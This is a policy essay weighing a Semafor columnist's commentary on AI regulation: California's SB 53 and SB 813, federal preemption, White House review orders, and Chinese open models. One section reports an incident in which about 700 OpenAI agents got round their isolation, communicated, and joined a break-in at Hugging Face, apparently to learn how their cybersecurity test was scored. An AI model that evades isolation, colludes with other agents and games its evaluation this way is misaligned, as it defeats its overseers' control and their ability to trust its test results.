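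The companies had more reason to fear what might come next. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later his administration published recommendations that went further, in the Governor of California's release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

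These are still only recommendations, but they go in the direction the companies feared. SB 53 may have contributed to them, since it directs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). Newsom's office gave a more immediate reason, citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments. Lawmakers might well have responded to those incidents even if SB 53 had never passed.

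### The 2026 law on independent verification

The best known of those incidents was the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored.

Albergotti used the investigation of that attack to question whether anyone can oversee AI at a reasonable price. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) wrote on September 4 about a new California framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that test AI models. He argued that such laws become outdated almost immediately, even when legislators pass them quickly. He wrote that models had become so vast that people needed other AI models to analyze them, and that investigating this one incident had taken the equivalent of $400,000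 in AI use, at OpenAI's expense.

The figure is right. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the cost at about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, accepted the free credits but took no payment. It sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days.

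That is a lot of money for a university or a small nonprofit, but not for a frontier developer. It is 0.4% of the $100 million a model would have had to cost for SB 1047 to apply. The investigation was also a poor guide to the price of routine testing, because METR was reconstructing an unusually complex attack that had already happened. METR still called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents or at least review the findings, The Decoder reported.

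Albergotti's doubt about feasibility is stronger than his doubt about cost. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. One investigator wrote that the difficulty of understanding incidents was growing faster than AI's ability to help, according to Semafor's unsigned news item *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026). METR also depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. More money would not solve either problem, but a law could help with access by requiring developers to open their records to investigators.

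#### What Newsom signed

Albergotti called the framework a "law" five days before Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9. The legislature had finished its work on the bill on August 30. Newsom also signed AB 1405 on September 9, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) confirmed. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls for AI comply with state law.

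SB 813 has the same agency designate independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide how these organizations apply, what qualifies them and when it can remove them. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

Albergotti's column gave the impression that these organizations would limit risks by testing models before release. The final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary" in its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Illinois went further in July 2026 and required major frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit.

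An early draft of the bill gave developers more reason to volunteer than the final law does. It told courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the other side could show otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

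#### Whether the law is already nimble

Albergotti wanted rules and best practices from "smart people who aren't afraid to be wrong and course-correct" instead of "frozen-in-time fixes". SB 813 comes close to that description. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods rather than following a single prescribed test, and once designated they must report each year on the standards and methods they use. The agency must regularly revise its criteria as technology changes, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. McNerney had used similar language two months before Albergotti, in a statement that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He called for standards from independent experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology."

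A more convincing complaint than Albergotti's would be that SB 813, though flexible, is optional and late. The law lets a verifier replace a test it finds useless, but a developer can ignore both the old test and the new one. The agency also has until 2028 just to set its criteria, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

The November recommendations would make outside checks mandatory. The leading companies have also moved in that direction. In March 2024 Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing, but wanted industry, government and academia to work out the details by trial and error. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified outsiders to conduct mandatory tests and the government to have the power to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047,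 supported both bills Newsom signed and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. Albergotti's 2025 description of companies resisting even modest rules no longer fit either company.

Albergotti did not describe the law he would prefer. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) offers one possibility. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who advised on the November recommendations, argues that legislators should spend less effort on fixed rules and more on institutions that can produce and update rules. She proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they trained a model, which tests they ran and what risks they knew about, but they would not have to pass any test to register. Businesses that buy AI would have to check that a model was registered, so the government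 could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. She also proposes markets in which private companies compete to develop better methods of regulation.

A law like this would address Albergotti's complaint about inflexible rules. The legislature would define the harms it wanted to prevent, empower an expert body to set tests, and require that body to review them on a fixed schedule. Companies would need notice of changes and a right to appeal.

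Such a law would also be open to his complaint about SB 1047, because a company could not be sure today what the experts would require next year. The June 2024 version of that bill gave a state body the power to update its computing threshold every year, which his column did not mention. Albergotti has asked for rules that are precise enough to plan around and loose enough to change quickly, but any law will have to give up some precision to gain flexibility, or some flexibility to gain precision.

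A state that often revises its rules creates a further problem for companies that operate nationwide. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both 2026 bills because it expected a separate California audit system to add to a patchwork of AI rules. Newsom called for national regulation on the day he signed the bills.

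## Federal rules, industry lobbying and open-source AI

Congress had been discussing national AI rules since 2023. On June 21 of that year, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, proposed the SAFE Innovation framework, a set of aims for future laws. He wanted to protect national security and workers and hold AI companies accountable without stifling innovation. He thought AI was developing too fast for ordinary hearings, so he also proposed "AI insight forums" with tech leaders, labor representatives and critics.

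Albergotti (2023), in *Schumer push marks the summer of AI regulation*, commented more on regulation in general than on Schumer's plan. He acknowledged real concerns about misinformation and scams, but thought generative AI was so new that its harms were "mostly theoretical". He wrote that regulators and AI companies were "really not that far apart". He was more worried about competition, since big companies would have "de facto monopolies" if no one else had the resources to comply with regulation.

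Albergotti took his main example from a Stanford study of Europe's draft AI Act. He wrote that OpenAI already complied with 25 of 48 categories, which would give it an advantage over companies that were further behind. In fact, 48 was the maximum score, because the researchers graded each model from 0 to 4 on 12 requirements. BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers, scored highest, with 36. Legal work still costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, but the study does not show that only very large companies could comply.

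California's bills later addressed this worry by exempting smaller developers, but Albergotti then criticized that exemption as a gap in SB 1047. Legislation that addresses one of his two objections usually strengthens the other.

The Senate held nine forums that autumn. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left committees to write the rules. No comprehensive law followed. When members of Congress released a bipartisan framework in June 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that it would establish the first broad federal approach to AI regulation.

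### Whether Washington should block state laws

The 2026 framework would also have temporarily overridden many state AI laws, which is called federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can sometimes bar states from regulating a subject altogether. A president cannot preempt state laws alone, but can sue states or try to withhold federal money from them.

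Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Republicans later dropped a similar provision from the annual defense bill because they disagreed among themselves, as Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* noted. In December, President Donald Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

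Semafor reported that by June 2026 the effort to quickly override state laws had lost momentum. When a reporter asked whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, replied, "It's June." *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the committee was still holding bipartisan talks in September.

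Albergotti reported in September 2025 that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to block state laws. Neither that report nor his 2026 reports on lobbying in Washington endorse or oppose a block. His criticism of California's bills doesn't settle whether he supports one, since someone can dislike a state's law and still think the state should be free to pass it. His complaint that AI laws quickly become outdated would also apply to a federal law, which could do more damage because states could not try anything else in the meantime.

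### The order that Trump postponed

Anthropic's Mythos model made the White House more interested in oversight. The company had limited the model's release because hackers could have used it against critical infrastructure. Trump's staff drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily let the government vet powerful models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, 2026, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

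In *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, Albergotti reported for Semafor that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to stop the order. His sources said the campaign worked because Musk and others appealed to accelerationists in the administration, including officials at the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff. Accelerationists argued that regulation could hold the United States back in its race with China. OpenAI supported the order, which would not have created a licensing system. Albergotti did not state a position on the order.

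Other accounts agree about Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Fortune (2026) reported that he called Trump that Thursday to object. Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. Musk wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Meta also said that Zuckerberg talked to Trump only afterward. Even if both denials are true, the two men could have lobbied Trump's aides, which would fit Albergotti's account, but Musk could hardly have campaigned against the order if he did not know what was in it.

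A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted". That is misleading, because the immediate worry was hacking, and a person could want the order without expecting AI to cause extinction.

Trump signed a lighter version of the AI order on June 2. In it, he asked companies for early access to their models and cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

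### What OpenAI wanted

Sam Altman visited Congress the next day. In *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*, Semafor reported that OpenAI wanted key states to pass uniform AI laws, which would serve as a de facto national standard while Congress was stuck. Albergotti's sources had told him in May that the White House approved of this strategy, despite its own order against unwelcome state laws. If states copy one another, a company that operates nationwide gets much of the benefit of preemption without a fight over states' rights.

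Altman asked Congress to fund testing of AI models but not to require developers to get approval before releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He also met Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a public fund to take half the equity of the leading AI companies. Sanders's spokesperson told Fortune that Altman did not commit to the proposal.

The Semafor article includes some judgments, though it has no marked opinion section. It calls Sanders's plan unlikely and new guardrails "increasingly plausible", but says the guardrails probably wouldn't change much. It says laws that made companies wait before releasing a model "could make an impact", but lawmakers might be unable to do anything about a runaway model that threatened humanity.

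That distinction is sound. A delay gives software companies time to fix flaws before hackers can use a new model to find them, but it does not help if the model causes harm before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-in the following month.

OpenAI's position changed again after the July incident. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that Altman told Congress he supported legislation to slow AI development. Companies were also trying to influence who would write the rules. Chalfant's *AI titans influencing regulation* (2026) noted that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all begun spending on politics.

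Albergotti has been skeptical that hostility to AI will win elections. In a comment to a Semafor colleague, he said that Democrats had embraced the backlash against tech companies a decade earlier and that "it didn't really get them anywhere", because people who hate technology still use it every day. The comparison may understate the anger over AI, since someone can use a chatbot at work and still vote against a data center that might raise local electricity bills.

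### The secret review framework

In August the White House told a few companies how the voluntary reviews would work but decided not to publish the details. In a Semafor column, Albergotti said the secrecy "does not inspire confidence" and pointed out that the government does not approve drugs by secret methods or run secret safety tests on cars.

Albergotti did not think officials were hiding a good safety test, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet." He cited the black box problem and compared AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress. He thought the reviews were mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway.

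The aviation comparison supports publishing the framework more than it supports accepting its secrecy. Flying became safer partly because investigators shared what they learned from crashes, so other manufacturers and airlines could avoid the same mistakes. The government could publish its procedures and general criteria while keeping a model's hacking results secret.

Because of the secrecy, companies that had not attended the briefing knew too little about the process and might not volunteer, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The leaked details did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website.

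Albergotti acknowledged that his comparison might fail in the worst case. If an AI model could permanently escape human control, he wrote, this would be the first technology "where we can't afford to learn that way." He attributed the fear to "the most extreme AI-safety critics" and did not endorse it. But given this concession, even someone who shares his low estimate of the risk has a reason to want strong tests before the first disaster.

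On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A source said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the idea during a state dinner the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). Gold is a colleague of Albergotti, and the article does not show what Albergotti thinks of the accord.

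### Suleyman's case against distillation

The August framework did not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By then Chinese companies dominated open-source AI, and American companies were accusing them of relying on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This is much cheaper than training a comparable model from scratch.

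Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, told Albergotti in an interview for Semafor that distillation, a shortcut that copies knowledge from another developer's model, often leads to a dead end. "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge," he said. Developers who distill a model never see its original training data and cannot know what its makers prioritized. According to the column, distillation can produce good small models for specific tasks, but they eventually fall behind across a wide range of work. Suleyman said Microsoft was building its own models with "zero distillation."

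Albergotti concluded that free open-source models "aren't a real alternative" to frontier models for the most useful work. He noted that demand for the most advanced models was growing far faster than demand for open ones, and said only that the limits of distillation "could be one of the reasons." The difference in demand is fair evidence of what customers prefer, though they may also be paying for convenience, support or security. Suleyman's argument also suits a company that sells its own expensive models.

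Microsoft nevertheless joined Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others in backing a July letter defending open models. The letter warned that broad restrictions could reduce competition and make businesses more dependent on companies with closed models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). It also argued that outside researchers can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Willison, a software developer who quoted the letter on his blog, was surprised that it defended distillation as a legitimate technique. This defense is consistent with Suleyman's view, since a legitimate technique can still produce inferior models.

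### Chinese models and the case against a ban

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said it looked almost as good as the best from Anthropic or OpenAI. But a week after the release, Albergotti wrote in Semafor that the early technical verdict was "meh", because the model was much worse than its American rivals at finding security flaws and used so much computation that it was not really cheap.

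Just before the dispute over Kimi K3 grew, Albergotti (2026) described Washington's options in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models*: security warnings, limits on government contractors and tighter controls on chip exports. He did not choose among them, and wrote that none would solve what American labs saw as the real problem, which was that Chinese companies had built their models with "essentially stolen goods".

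A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued in *AI is just software* that distillation was no more theft than AI companies' use of his book as training data, a use he supported. He thought competitors were always going to catch up, and that frontier labs could still do well by improving their models and the products around them. In his view, if the labs could not find a way to make money from "the most powerful software ever created", they did not deserve to survive.

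The comparison with his book shows an inconsistency in the labs' complaint, since they also learned from other people's work without asking. But how a company obtains the material also matters. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a federal judge ruled that training on books could be fair use but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. Similarly, distillation could be acceptable even if using fake accounts to get the data could be fraud. The Atlantic Council favors enforcing rules against such conduct instead of barring private companies from running public models.

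Albergotti also opposed a ban because "you can't stop software at the border". He is right that a ban would not stop a hacker who could download a copy, but it could still affect banks, hospitals and other companies that obey the law. The government may not need a ban, because procurement rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure can make companies drop Chinese models, according to sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Such measures could protect American labs' sales and keep a suspect model out of sensitive systems, but would do little about criminals or terrorists.

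Export controls on chips are different because chips are physical goods. Albergotti wrote that controls would not stop distillation but might limit China's capacity to run models, which he considered more important. A speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion largely agreed. The speaker argued that distillation replaces only part of training, so the United States should cut Chinese companies off from the computing power they need to do the rest and to serve customers worldwide.

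Calling AI "just software" supports Albergotti's argument about trade more than his argument about safety, because ordinary software does not have the black box problem he has repeatedly stressed. He acknowledged the danger in his other July column, writing that users could strip the safeguards from open models and that hackers might find such models valuable. He thought current Chinese models were not capable enough to do much damage, but that future ones could be.

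Just Security was more worried about existing models. It cited tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Those results show that the safeguards were weak, but they don't measure how much the answers would help a criminal. The article also acknowledged that companies can inspect open models and run them entirely on American hardware, which reduces some risks.

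Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed a blanket ban but favored controls based on a model's capabilities and the risk of misuse, TechRepublic reported. Such controls would be more precise than treating every Chinese model alike, but they would still be hard to enforce against anyone who already had a copy.

Albergotti called a ban "futile" and wanted people to prepare for powerful models that anyone could download and use without safeguards. In late July he argued that Washington's "best counterpunch" would be to help companies use Chinese models safely, Semafor reported. That would help businesses avoid back doors and data leaks, but protecting everyone else from misuse requires separate defenses. His advice to prepare is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while preparing vaccines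 and hospitals for a new pathogen can take years.
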